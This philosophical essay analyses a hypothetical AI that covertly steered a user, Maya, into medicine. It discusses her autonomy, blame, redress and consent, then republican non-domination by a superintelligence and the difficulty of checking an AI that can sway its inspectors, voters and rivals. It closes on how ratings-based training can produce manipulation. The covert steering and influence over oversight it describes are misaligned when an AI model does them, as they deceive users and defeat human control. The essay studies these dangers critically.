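A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, full moral status brings a very strong presumption against killing someone, experimenting on them or interfering with them in similar ways. The encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the Kantian view that people owe each other respect because they can choose their actions for reasons, whatever else is true of them. Maya never lost that capacity. The AI relied on it, since a film about doctors would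 not have affected someone who couldn't think about what it showed her.

A person whose thinking an AI has arranged may have less of this capacity than most people, but could still have equal status. Carter (2021) argued in *Basic Equality Revisited* that equal status depends on a "range property", which people have equally if they fall anywhere within a certain range. A farm just inside the Welsh border is as much in Wales as Cardiff is. Some adults reason better than others, but all those above the threshold have the same status. Carter had already argued, in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and attending only to their outward features as agents. For example, an official at a polling station may check Maya's name and address, but should not ask how she came by her opinions.

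The encyclopedia also distinguishes basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself, and most adults have it. Ideal autonomy means being fully authentic and free of manipulation, which perhaps nobody achieves. The AI may have moved Maya further from ideal autonomy, but her friend can't conclude from this that other people should now make her decisions.

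If being steered lowered a person's status, wrongdoers would benefit from steering people. An AI could weaken people's claims against it by steering them more. Much more brutal manipulation might destroy someone's ability to reason and leave her needing others to look after her. But small children need that too, and few people think this makes harming them less serious.

### Does she stand behind what she wants?

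The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based autonomy on the desires people have about their own desires. A smoker may have a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire not to act on it. On Frankfurt's view, people are autonomous if they act on the desires they want to act on and identify with those desires wholeheartedly. Course notes from Pomona College discuss his example of an unwilling addict, who isn't free because his will is not the one he wants to have.

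Maya passes this test easily. She wants to treat patients and is glad, without reservation, that she does. How she came to want it makes no difference. In a 2002 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, Frankfurt accepted that a manipulator might give someone "a new character" and that this person would then be responsible for what she did with it. He reasoned that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether they include other people's designs.

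On this view, the AI's records matter only if they change how Maya feels now. If she reads them and still wholeheartedly wants to be a doctor, she remains autonomous. If she comes to distrust that desire and wishes it would stop motivating her, she loses some of her autonomy that evening. It seems strange that an honest employee could reduce her autonomy when a year of covert steering had not.

Frankfurt's earlier work leaves more room for Maya to complain. In 1971 he wrote that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his second-order desires is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The match in Maya's case wasn't entirely her own doing, though it wasn't chance either.

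The case of Beth, a student in Cyr's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), is a more serious problem. Her professor wants her to give up her hobbies and friendships and do nothing but study. When he can't persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly change what she cares about. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned, but she weighs the reasons and stays at home. If she also approves of her new priorities, she seems to meet Frankfurt's conditions, although the professor chose those priorities for her. The encyclopedia's entry on autonomy notes that manipulation can taint people's judgements about their desires as easily as it taints the desires. Asking whether Beth approves of her approval only raises the same doubt.

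### Does it matter how she came to want it?

Some properties depend only on how a thing is now, such as its weight. Others depend on its past, since a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. Frankfurt thought of autonomy as more like weight, but John Christman thought it was more like sunburn. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman asked how a person would have reacted to the process that gave her a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which are roughly these:

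1. She paid attention to how the desire was developing and didn't resist, or she wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains why she didn't resist.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

If Maya had noticed at 24 what the AI was doing, she would probably have told it to stop. In that case her desire to be a doctor fails the first condition, however happy she is now. She might have welcomed the same interest in medicine if she had come across the films by chance. But Christman's test concerns the process that formed the desire, and she would have resisted this one.

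Christman later changed the test. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the 2009 version, which concerns a person's basic values and commitments. To pass, she must be able to act on them and reflect on them critically. The test also requires that she would not feel alienated from a value if she thought hard about its history, under a variety of conditions and with nothing distorting her reflection. She is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it can't be part of an acceptable story of her life.

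After reading the records, Maya might say that she hates what the AI did but still wants to be a doctor. She is then alienated from the AI but not from medicine, so she passes the later test, though she probably fails the earlier one. The later test's result seems right for a woman of 34. She has worked hundreds of night shifts since the AI chose those films, and she could have left at any time. Her desire to be a doctor now rests largely on what she knows of the job.

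But the later test may be too easy to pass. People who have lived with a choice for ten years usually find some acceptable explanation for it. A skilled manipulator could also prepare them for the day they learn the truth. Christman warned in 1991 that conditioning might be strong enough for people to go on identifying with a desire even after learning where it came from. The requirement that nothing distorts a person's reflection should exclude such cases, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anything has.

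Quante also thinks "alienation" is ambiguous. Some mornings Maya may feel as if she is living somebody else's life, but the feeling is gone by lunchtime. If any alienation ruled out autonomy, hardly anyone would be autonomous, but if only a complete breakdown in someone's sense of herself did so, the test would exclude almost nobody. Quante prefers to treat people as autonomous by default and to question that assumption when there are particular reasons for doubt. The records give us good reason to doubt how far Maya's choice at 24 was her own, but much less reason to doubt her decision this year to specialise in kidney disease.

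Mele compares Beth with Ann, who has the same values but developed them herself. He thinks Beth lacks autonomy because she acquired her values in a way that bypassed her ability to assess them, and she can't shed them. The AI didn't bypass Maya's judgement, and she could have lost interest in medicine at any point, so Mele's own condition also gives no reason to think she lacked autonomy. This suggests that either she was autonomous or someone can interfere with a person's autonomy without bypassing her judgement. The second seems more likely, because the AI hid a fact from her that she would have wanted to take into account.

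### Diana, Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers usually discuss whether manipulated people are responsible for their actions as part of a debate about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one possible future. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true. Two well-known arguments against this view start with a case in which someone arranges another person's behaviour.

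Mele's zygote argument, from his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006), is about a goddess called Diana who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the case. Diana knows the exact state of her deterministic universe and all its laws. She uses this knowledge to create a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who lives an ordinary life until, thirty years later, he does the very thing that brings about Diana's event. The argument has three steps:

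1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
2. In the relevant respects, Ernie came into existence no differently from anyone else in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for what they do.

Mele himself takes no side on whether compatibilism is true. Derk Pereboom does, and he argues against it with four cases in which Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons:

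1. Just before Plum considers what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White.
2. The neuroscientists instead program Plum at the start of his life to reason in this way later on.
3. Nobody programs Plum, but his community trains him from childhood to reason this selfishly.
4. Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe, reasons in the same way and kills White.

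Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case. He finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in any of the four. He argues that the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined every decision.

Pereboom makes sure that Plum can still respond to reasons and approves of the desire he acts on. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he imagines that the neuroscientists can measure selfishness and give Plum exactly 15 units, the least that will make him kill White. If Plum had just received a bigger pay rise than he expected, the neuroscientists would have needed 16 units, and with 15 he would have spared White. Maya's AI also got its result by adding a little to tendencies she already had.

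### The hard line

Compatibilists who take the "hard line" deny that manipulation removes Plum's responsibility. In *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2008) starts from the fourth case and works back to the first. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum of the fourth case is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, the same holds for the first. She should conclude at most that she doesn't know whether Plum is responsible. McKenna adds that becoming a parent or converting to a religion can change people radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet people usually still consider new parents responsible for what they do.

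Fischer argues similarly in *Zygote Argument Remixed* that if there are good general grounds for compatibilism, what somebody intended when Ernie came into being is irrelevant to Ernie's responsibility thirty years later. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases don't support the zygote argument.

The hard line is much easier to accept when the manipulation is mild than in Mele's case of Sally, one of the gentlest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of a man who enjoys killing, and the next day she murders a neighbour she had found unpleasant. Frankfurt would apparently have to hold Sally fully responsible. Some philosophers soften this by saying she is responsible but less to blame than the man whose values she received.

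### The soft line

Compatibilists who take the "soft line" agree that some manipulated people aren't responsible, but argue that manipulation differs from ordinary causes in a relevant way. For Mele, the difference in Sally's case is that the psychologists bypassed her ability to assess her values. Bypassing can't explain what is wrong in Ernie's case, because Diana acted before he had any abilities to bypass. Mele therefore suggests that a compatibilist has to take the hard line about Ernie.

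Other soft-liners think the manipulator makes the difference. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss two examples from Gideon Yaffe. One man grows up in a dark room because somebody is determined to make him docile. Another grows up in the same conditions through bad luck. If the second man started to become less docile, nothing would stop him, but the first man's captor would make him docile again. As Yaffe says, "fewer lives are available" to the first man.

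Yaffe's account fits Maya better than Mele's does, because the AI watched her reactions and adjusted its suggestions whenever she drifted towards the theatre. De Marco and Cyr object that if the psychologists died straight after altering Sally, she would seem no more responsible, even though nobody was left to correct her. They suggest one possible reply is that a manipulator with enough foresight can allow for every likely deviation in advance. A superintelligence might be able to do that.

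However, in another of their examples, an electromagnetic storm changes gentle Natalie exactly as the psychologists changed Sally, and Natalie also kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible, a manipulator can't be the whole explanation. Bypassing explains her case but not Ernie's, where the explanation is the manipulator's control. Soft-liners may need both explanations, although that makes their position less elegant.

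Turyn (2026) gives a more recent reply in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, arguing that the neuroscientists mask Plum's rational abilities. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but the foam keeps it from breaking. Plum likewise still has his abilities, but the manipulation keeps him from using them as he otherwise would. Something like this may have happened to Maya on a small scale. She knows how to discount advice from people with an agenda, but she saw no reason to because the AI hid its agenda.

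### How much of the blame passes to the AI?

At 24, Maya had promised her friend she would help with the company's first production, whichever career she chose. She pulled out a week before the opening to take a late place at medical school, and the production collapsed. The AI had foreseen this and steered her anyway.

| View | Is Maya to blame? | Is the developer to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard line | Yes, since she broke a promise knowingly and for reasons she accepted | Yes, for steering her |
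| Soft line, based on bypassing | Yes, since the AI worked through her judgement | Yes, for steering her |
| Soft line, based on the manipulator's control | Less than if nobody had steered her | Yes, for steering her and leaving her fewer ways to turn out |
| Pereboom | Not if determinism is true | Not if determinism is true |

Pereboom's answer concerns the blame people deserve simply for knowingly doing wrong. If determinism means that Maya doesn't deserve such blame, then neither does the developer, because causes beyond its control determined its decisions too. His argument therefore gives Maya no special excuse. The other three views hold the developer responsible, but only the one based on the manipulator's control makes Maya less to blame than she would be if nobody had steered her.

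Blaming the developer doesn't have to reduce Maya's share of the blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that people divide up. If a man talks his brother into robbing a shop, both can be fully to blame for the robbery. De Marco and Cyr likewise say that one can hold a view focused on the manipulator without treating responsibility as zero-sum. Maya knew about her promise and could have asked the medical school for another week, so she still owes her friend an apology. How much the developer is to blame depends on what it intended, what it foresaw and how carefully it checked.

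The connection to the AI also weakens over time. Dr Maya wouldn't be in the hospital without the AI, but if she alters a patient's notes this year to hide a mistake, the AI neither aimed at the cover-up nor made it harder for her to be honest. De Marco and Cyr report McKenna's earlier suggestion that manipulated people can be as responsible as others for what they do but responsible for fewer things, because they aren't responsible for the character they act from. Maya could then be fully responsible for altering the notes and only partly responsible for having become a doctor.

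The same reasoning applies to credit. Mele also imagines psychologists giving the killer Sally's kindness overnight, after which he does a series of charitable deeds. Many people would give him no credit for the first. But Maya's patients have good reason to thank her, because she, not the AI, passed her exams and sat with them at four in the morning.

Even if Maya deserves some blame for letting her friend down, the developer has little standing to blame her. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Patrick Todd thinks that someone who planned another person's whole life could not fairly blame him for living it as planned. He takes this as evidence that nobody is blameworthy in a deterministic universe. Other philosophers reply that planners can't blame their victims because the planners were involved in the wrongdoing themselves. That explanation fits the developer well, and it still allows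 Maya's friend to complain.

### Can she approve of it now?

Suppose Maya thinks it over for a month and then writes to the developer to say she is glad it happened. This is later endorsement, which is approval of an influence after the event, whereas consent is permission given beforehand. If a neighbour borrows someone's car without asking and the owner later says she doesn't mind, she has forgiven him, but he still took it without permission. Likewise, Maya can forgive the developer and give up any claim to redress, but the AI still didn't have her permission when she was 24.

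The person's approval might still be evidence that the AI did her good, but successful brainwashing also produces approval. When a cult's methods work, its members say they are grateful, and more effective methods make their gratitude more sincere.

A person's approval can be weak evidence that an influence was good for her. Suppose an AI steers 200 people into medicine, which suits half of them. Ten years later, 95 of the 100 well-suited people say they are glad, and so do 90 of the 100 badly suited people. Someone who says she is glad then has a 95 in 185 chance of being in the right career, or about 51%, barely above the 50% chance for the whole group. If only 30 of the badly suited people were glad, the chance would be 76%. So we need to know how many people would approve of the influence even if it had been bad for them. The AI could probably have steered Maya away from medicine and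 made her a contented actor who was just as glad of its influence.

Maya's approval would mean more if she had read all the records, talked to people who disagreed with her and heard from doctors who regretted their choice. It would also mean more if the AI had never tried to make her grateful. If a developer trained the AI to win people's later endorsement, that endorsement would lose much of its value as evidence.

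### Sour grapes

Even so, the literature on adaptive preferences offers reasons to give some weight to what Maya says about her own life. People form adaptive preferences in response to their circumstances, typically by wanting less when they can't get more. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. He thought that preferences formed in this way aren't autonomous. One later explanation for why they aren't is that people form them without realising it. Deliberately training oneself to want what one can have is different, and may even increase one's autonomy.

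Maya's wish to be a doctor wasn't sour grapes, since she could have had either career. But her current opinion that acting would have bored her might be. She would find it hard to start again at 34, and this opinion makes that easier to accept. The AI didn't cause that adaptation, and most people her age have done something similar.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried that adaptive preferences lead people away from things that are objectively good for them and hold back change in developing countries. But Breakey notes that few writers would disregard such preferences altogether. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader warned against assuming that deprived people who accept bad conditions can't think for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the best food may know exactly what she is giving up and have good reasons to keep the peace.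 Khader wanted outsiders to discuss such preferences with the people who have them instead of overriding them. According to the encyclopedia's notes on autonomy, denying someone's autonomy because of her commitments also implies that she has no authentic voice in debates about whether those commitments are valid.

Khader's warning applies to Maya's friend, who is sure that the real Maya would have chosen the theatre. He wanted her in his company, and he can dismiss any objection she makes as the AI's work. Nothing she says could then count against his theory, which is a good reason to distrust it.

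David Enoch, who asks whether consent based on adaptive preferences is valid, distinguishes two values within autonomy. Non-alienation is roughly living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say. Maya's contentment is only weak evidence that medicine fits her deepest commitments, but she doesn't need to prove that it does to have the final say about her career.

Her consent to most other things is therefore as valid as anyone's. She can agree to an operation, get married or sign a lease. Her contract with the hospital should bind her too, if the hospital knew nothing about the AI and relied on her signature in good faith. If the hospital had secretly paid for the steering, holding her to the contract would be unfair, because the hospital would be benefiting from its own wrong.

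### What does anyone owe her now?

If the developer broke a duty to Maya, it owes the apology and redress to her in particular. It should first make sure the AI is no longer steering her, since an apology means little while the wrong continues.

Then the developer should tell her what happened, even though this could hurt her and a happy doctor may seem better off not knowing. Not telling her would be another covert decision about her life, and the developer has an obvious interest in her not knowing. It could send her a letter saying that it has information about how an AI influenced her career, and let her choose how much to read. An independent person with the full records should write the letter, since the AI could word it to keep her content.

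She may also want help reconsidering. The developer could pay for six months' leave, or for advice from someone with no stake in whether she stays in medicine. Nobody should push her towards the theatre to balance the earlier push. She may decide within a fortnight that she is happy where she is.

Compensation is harder to work out. Nobody knows what Maya's life in the theatre would have been like, and she may well be richer and happier as a doctor. If compensation is only for being made worse off, she might get nothing. But people can owe something for a wrong that did no lasting harm. For example, a man who reads his sister's diary and puts it back still owes her something. The developer could pay Maya something in recognition of the wrong and give up any money it made from steering her. If she decides to leave medicine, it should also pay for her retraining, since she might not have needed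 it otherwise.

If the AI tried to reverse the change by secretly steering Maya back towards the theatre, it would be covertly influencing her again, now as a doctor of 34. It would also have no original state to restore, because at 24 she had no settled career plan, and few people would want their indecision back. Bennett, in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, argues that forcing brain-altering treatments on criminal offenders fails to respect them, even though society has reason to want them to change. If that is right, changing Maya must be even harder to justify, because she has done nothing to deserve it.

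Undoing a change isn't always a second wrong. If doctors found gentle Sally the morning after the psychologists altered her, before she had hurt anyone, most people would want them to restore her old values even if she objected. Somebody had replaced her settled values overnight, and a neighbour's life was at risk. None of this is true of Maya, who has spent ten years building friendships and a working life around what she now cares about. If she wants to care about the theatre again, she can ask for help, and her friend can tell her openly why he thinks she should.

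## Is the mere power to steer people already a wrong?

Suppose that the AI, unlike in the earlier cases, never uses its power over Maya. It predicts her as well as before and could still lead her to the theatre or to medicine within a year, but it chooses at random between equally good suggestions. At 25 she chooses medicine after long arguments with her father and her friend. Nobody has steered her, but the AI could have arranged a different choice at any time, and some philosophers think this power alone makes her unfree.

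### The kindly master

In *Republicanism*, the political philosopher Pettit (1997) revived an idea of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. On this view, freedom means that nobody dominates you. One agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It is able to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in some of the choices that the other is in a position to make.

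"Arbitrary" here means unchecked rather than unreasonable, so a wise master's power over a slave is as arbitrary as a foolish master's. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, adds that the stronger party doesn't have to answer to anyone.

If freedom only requires that nobody interferes, as Isaiah Berlin thought, a slave whose kindly master never gives an order seems to be free. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains what this slave lacks by using Berlin's own picture of a free choice as a row of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any of the doors when he likes, people get through only because he lets them, even when every door is open. Berlin had pointed out that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to enjoy prison. It would be just as odd if someone could free herself by staying on good terms with the doorkeeper. The Stanford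 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports a similar point by Victoria Costa, that wives who avoid their husbands' interference through flattery or by keeping out of the way are still in their husbands' power.

People can be dominated without knowing it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone who learns only afterwards that she was in another's power was unfree at the time, provided the dominator knew about the power. He also distinguishes power that somebody has from power that somebody might acquire. Maya may be dominated by an AI that can steer her today, but not by one that a company might build next year, though she might reasonably worry about it.

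### Well-kept pets

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's account to argue that people should not want even a friendly superintelligence. He had in mind a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that intelligent machines might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
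2. Anyone who wants to be free should want nobody to dominate them.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not it ever does.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence could do that.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow gave most of his attention to the fourth step. He argued that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. It might also ask people what they wanted and listen to them, as governments do. But citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and Sparrow doubted that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. He thought people would stay free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests. He doubted that anyone could build such a machine, or that something with such limits on its desires would still be a genuine agent.

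Sparrow also appealed to Pettit's "eyeball test". Free people can look each other in the eye without reason to fear or defer to each other's power. Pets can't do this with their owners, even if their owners feed them well.

Luck replied by applying Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful being could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow it. Luck found that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God at least as well as to an AI. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, which will surprise people who want God to exist.

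Luck attacked the first premise, that people should want to be free, but didn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate them. He argued that people shouldn't want complete freedom. In his example, a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that can't act against human interests would let this happen, and Luck thinks the future would be clearly better with an AI that could act against those interests and stepped in. He concluded that people should want to be "optimally" free, which allows for an agent that would interfere only when that was right. He also cited Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' unchecked power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

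This reply succeeds against Sparrow's conclusion as Luck presents it. Freedom is one good among several, so losing some of it can't show by itself that people should reject a friendly AI. But Luck also claims that if such an AI turned out to be bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, as long as the right kind of agent was responsible. That doesn't follow, because a loss can be worth accepting and still be bad for the person, as when a patient rightly agrees to an amputation.

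Luck's examples also justify much less power than Maya's AI has. The humans in his story are about to destroy other civilisations, and the AI could stop them openly, whereas Maya's choice of career threatens nobody. Parents' power over children normally shrinks as the children grow up, and Luck accepts that adults are in a different position. On the conception of God he uses, God's goodness follows from his other qualities, but an AI's goodness would depend on how well people had built it, and other people would have to find out whether the builders had succeeded. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

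### Power that works by talking

The pets in Sparrow's argument have an owner who could lock them in. Maya's AI can only talk, so it is less obvious that it could interfere with her. Pettit says people interfere with a choice when they remove an option, replace it (for instance, by attaching a penalty) or misrepresent it. Credible threats to do any of these also count. Misrepresenting an option includes manipulating how someone understands it. Maya's AI would arguably do this if it showed her only the attractive side of the theatre, even if every remark was true. Her career is also the kind of choice Pettit wants to protect, since his list of basic liberties includes the freedom to change occupation.

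Someone who doubts that true remarks can misrepresent anything might prefer Rainer Forst's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Forst thinks power is the capacity to get people to think or do what they otherwise wouldn't have. It works through what they see as justified, so a teacher and a gently persuasive friend both have it. It becomes domination when it denies people their right to give and receive justifications as equals. A hidden plan for Maya's career would deny her that right, because she couldn't ask for reasons for a plan she didn't know about.

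If being able to persuade people were enough for domination, though, domination would be everywhere. Marilyn Friedman pointed out that naturally persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings, even if they never do. Matthew Kramer made a similar objection with a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but never would. Friedman suggested that only actual or attempted interference should count as domination. Another solution is to count a power as domination only if its holder could use it without much risk of punishment. A charming cousin who talked Maya out of her savings might face the police, and would certainly have to answer to the rest of the family. An AI that chose a recipe for its effect on her career would risk very little, because the recipe would look exactly like an innocent one.

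It also matters whether the power is directed at a particular person. A locksmith could probably open Maya's front door, and this doesn't bother her. But if a neighbour had secretly cut a key to it, she would object even if he had never used it. An AI that is good at persuading people in general is like the locksmith, while one that has worked out how Maya in particular will react to each kind of remark is more like the neighbour.

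### Does it help if the AI never would?

An AI might be disposed never to steer anyone. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of Pettit deny that self-restraint even reduces domination, since a slave owner who promises to be gentle still owns slaves. Pettit wrote in 2012 that domination persists unless something external removes the option of interfering or puts it "cognitively off the menu". On his view, an internal obstacle ends domination only if it disables the power-holder as a deep-seated neurosis does.

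By this standard, an AI that considers steering Maya and decides against it still dominates her, but an AI that can't form a plan to steer her may not. Sparrow would ask whether the second AI is still an agent. Luck answers that most people are agents even though they can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, which seems right.

We also need to know who can change the disposition. If the developer could retrain the AI in an afternoon, Maya would depend on the developer's goodwill instead of the AI's. If nobody could ever retrain it, the developer would not have this power over her, but everyone would be stuck with any mistake in what the AI counts as steering. The disposition would be a better check if independent inspectors could confirm it and the developer needed their agreement to change it.

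### The case for objecting only to interference

Many philosophers think Pettit has misdescribed what is wrong with the kindly master. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) reports that Kramer and Ian Carter questioned whether explaining the harms of domination requires a new idea of freedom. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Carter's explanation that people in someone's power are less free because they are more likely to suffer interference. The kindly master may lose his temper, or die and leave the slave to a cruel nephew. On this view, if there were no chance that the AI would steer Maya, its power would not make her less free.

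The best argument that the mere power to steer people is not a wrong is that agents wrong people by what they do or fail to do, and being able to steer Maya is neither. If Maya's aunt suddenly became able to talk anybody into anything, she wouldn't have wronged her neighbours just by gaining that ability. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) likewise treats domination through AI as influence that one party actually exerts over another's choices.

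The example of slavery may also mislead us. A slave's master can sell him, the law treats him as property, and his neighbours look down on him. Pettit himself quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". So we can agree that the kindly master's slave is unfree without being sure that unused power is the reason. In the same paper, Pettit discusses Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband has legal power over her. Niko Kolodny, who holds a rival theory, objects to people ranking as one another's inferiors. Pettit takes this theory to imply that Nora's problem would be solved if her husband were completely well-meaning. Pettit disagrees, because she would still depend on his staying that way.

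Pettit answers the argument from probability by saying that Maya has two separate grounds for concern. The AI might steer her, and she is in its power however small the chance of that is. The disagreement over whether anything is left to object to when the chance is zero seems to rest on conflicting intuitions. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) takes a middle position, arguing that domination makes people's freedom less valuable but doesn't reduce how much of it they have.

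In practice, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Nobody could be certain that an AI would never steer Maya, especially if it could persuade the people who were trying to find out, so Carter also has good reason to want checks on the AI. Pettit doesn't claim that domination always involves a wrongdoer. He says people can complain of it to a bystander, such as the state, that can put things right.

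If the AI has never steered Maya or tried to, it probably hasn't wronged her. Her complaint is against the developer, which chose to build a system with this power over her and put it in her kitchen without any check. A government that knew about the system and did nothing may also owe her an explanation.

### Checking a power that can shape its checkers

Republican political theorists have long worried that a state strong enough to protect its citizens is also strong enough to dominate them. They usually answer that power isn't arbitrary if the people under it can control it. But an AI that talks to everyone most evenings might also shape people's views about controlling it.

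Enforceable rules are the simplest check. Frank Lovett argued in his earlier work that power stops being arbitrary when effective, commonly known rules reliably constrain it. He accepted that under such rules even apartheid might have stopped being domination, though it would still have been oppressive. A rule could require Maya's AI to draw lots between equally good suggestions. If an inspector enforces the rule by asking the AI why it chose the stew, the AI can persuade the inspector to excuse it. The rule is harder to evade if the inspector doesn't have to listen to the AI, for instance because a separate machine draws the lots and keeps a record. However, the AI could still influence the people who decide whether to keep the rule.

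Pettit relies more on contestation, which is people's ability to challenge those in power in the courts, in the media and on the streets. He says this requires independent media and reliable information about what the government is doing. Maya can't challenge influence she can't see, so auditors or employees with access to the AI's records would have to do it for her. More seriously, the AI could leave everyone's right to complain untouched while changing what they think is worth complaining about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry about people who are unwilling to contest their position because they have so thoroughly absorbed the ideas that justify it. Contestation would survive only if enough people learned about the AI from sources it didn't influence.

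Being able to leave also limits power. An employee who could easily get an equally good job depends little on her boss. Maya could stop using the AI tonight, but it could make sure she never wanted to. Even if she left, it could influence her through her father and her friend if they still talked to it. She would be safer if leaving didn't depend on her becoming suspicious, for example if everybody changed advisers each January and the old one deleted its records.

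Unlike human inspectors, a rival AI adviser might be as clever as the AI it is checking. If Maya's usual AI kept sending her to towns with theatres, an AI from another company could notice and tell her. But evenly matched rivals don't necessarily make anyone free. Andreas Schmidt argues that two equally good gunslingers in a place without law, each able to kill the other, dominate each other. Maya is worse off than either gunslinger, because she has no comparable power over the AIs. The rival's warning helps only if she believes it, and her usual AI may be able to persuade her that the rival is lying. The rival also may not be independent if both companies have built their products on the same model.

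Public control over the AI's aims would come closest to Pettit's ideal. He thinks a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. Someone who dislikes a law can then put it down to tough luck rather than a hostile will. People could similarly vote on what an AI may try to bring about, but the AI could influence the vote.

Suppose a million people vote on whether to relax the rule against steering. Of these, 900,000 have made up their minds and are evenly split, and each of the other 100,000 is equally likely to vote either way. A single remark like those in the earlier calculation raises an undecided person's chance of voting yes from 50% to 52.5%. If the AI makes one such remark to each undecided person, it gives the yes side an average lead of 5,000 votes. Chance would typically move that lead by only about 300, so the yes side would almost always win. Every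 voter would still have an equal share of control over the AI, and each would be unlikely to notice that anything had happened.

The public would have limited control over an AI even if the AI did not influence voters. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. In one version, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is. In another version, the humans are allowed to do only things that ants would recognise, and colonies die of a fungus that the humans are forbidden to treat. Voters might likewise forbid an AI to steer people's careers but be unable to imagine what else it could do to them.

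In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that checks like these have worked independently only because rulers and ruled have always had roughly comparable minds. Against a superintelligence, the checks would all depend on the same human ability to understand what it was doing, so they would weaken together. Rost thinks that better institutions can't solve this problem and that it calls for a new theory of non-domination.

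That may be too pessimistic about influence by conversation, because people don't have to outwit an AI that they never talk to. Courts deal with a milder version of the problem by forbidding lawyers to speak to jurors in private, rather than by searching for jurors whom no lawyer could sway. A country could bar the people who inspect an AI, or who draft the questions for a vote on it, from using it. It would be much harder to stop the AI from talking to their families and to the journalists they read.

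## Can acceptable influence be defined for a machine?

Inspectors who enforce a rule against steering can use their judgement in hard cases, as courts do. A developer training an AI to follow the rule needs a more exact definition, because training adjusts a system according to scores, and whatever the scores leave out has no effect on what it learns. Developers often score an AI by how well it satisfies people, which can make steering more likely.

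### How pleasing people can turn into changing them

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, gets a score for the results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose Maya gives each evening's chat a mark out of ten, and the developer trains the AI to earn high marks. While she is undecided about her career, she is restless and gives an average of 6. If she settled on any career, she would relax and give 8. The AI can raise its marks by making better suggestions or by getting her to settle on any career, and the marks don't distinguish between the two. If higher marks tend to follow remarks that settle people's minds, across many users, training will make the AI more likely to produce such remarks, even if nobody at the company wants this and the AI has no idea that it is changing her.

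*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes other ways language models might come to manipulate people. They could imitate manipulative characters in the novels they learn from, or manipulate people because it helps them reach some other goal. They could also learn to manipulate through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which developers use people's ratings to build a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and train the model to score well on it. An authoritative tone can then raise the model's score by fooling raters into approving wrong answers.

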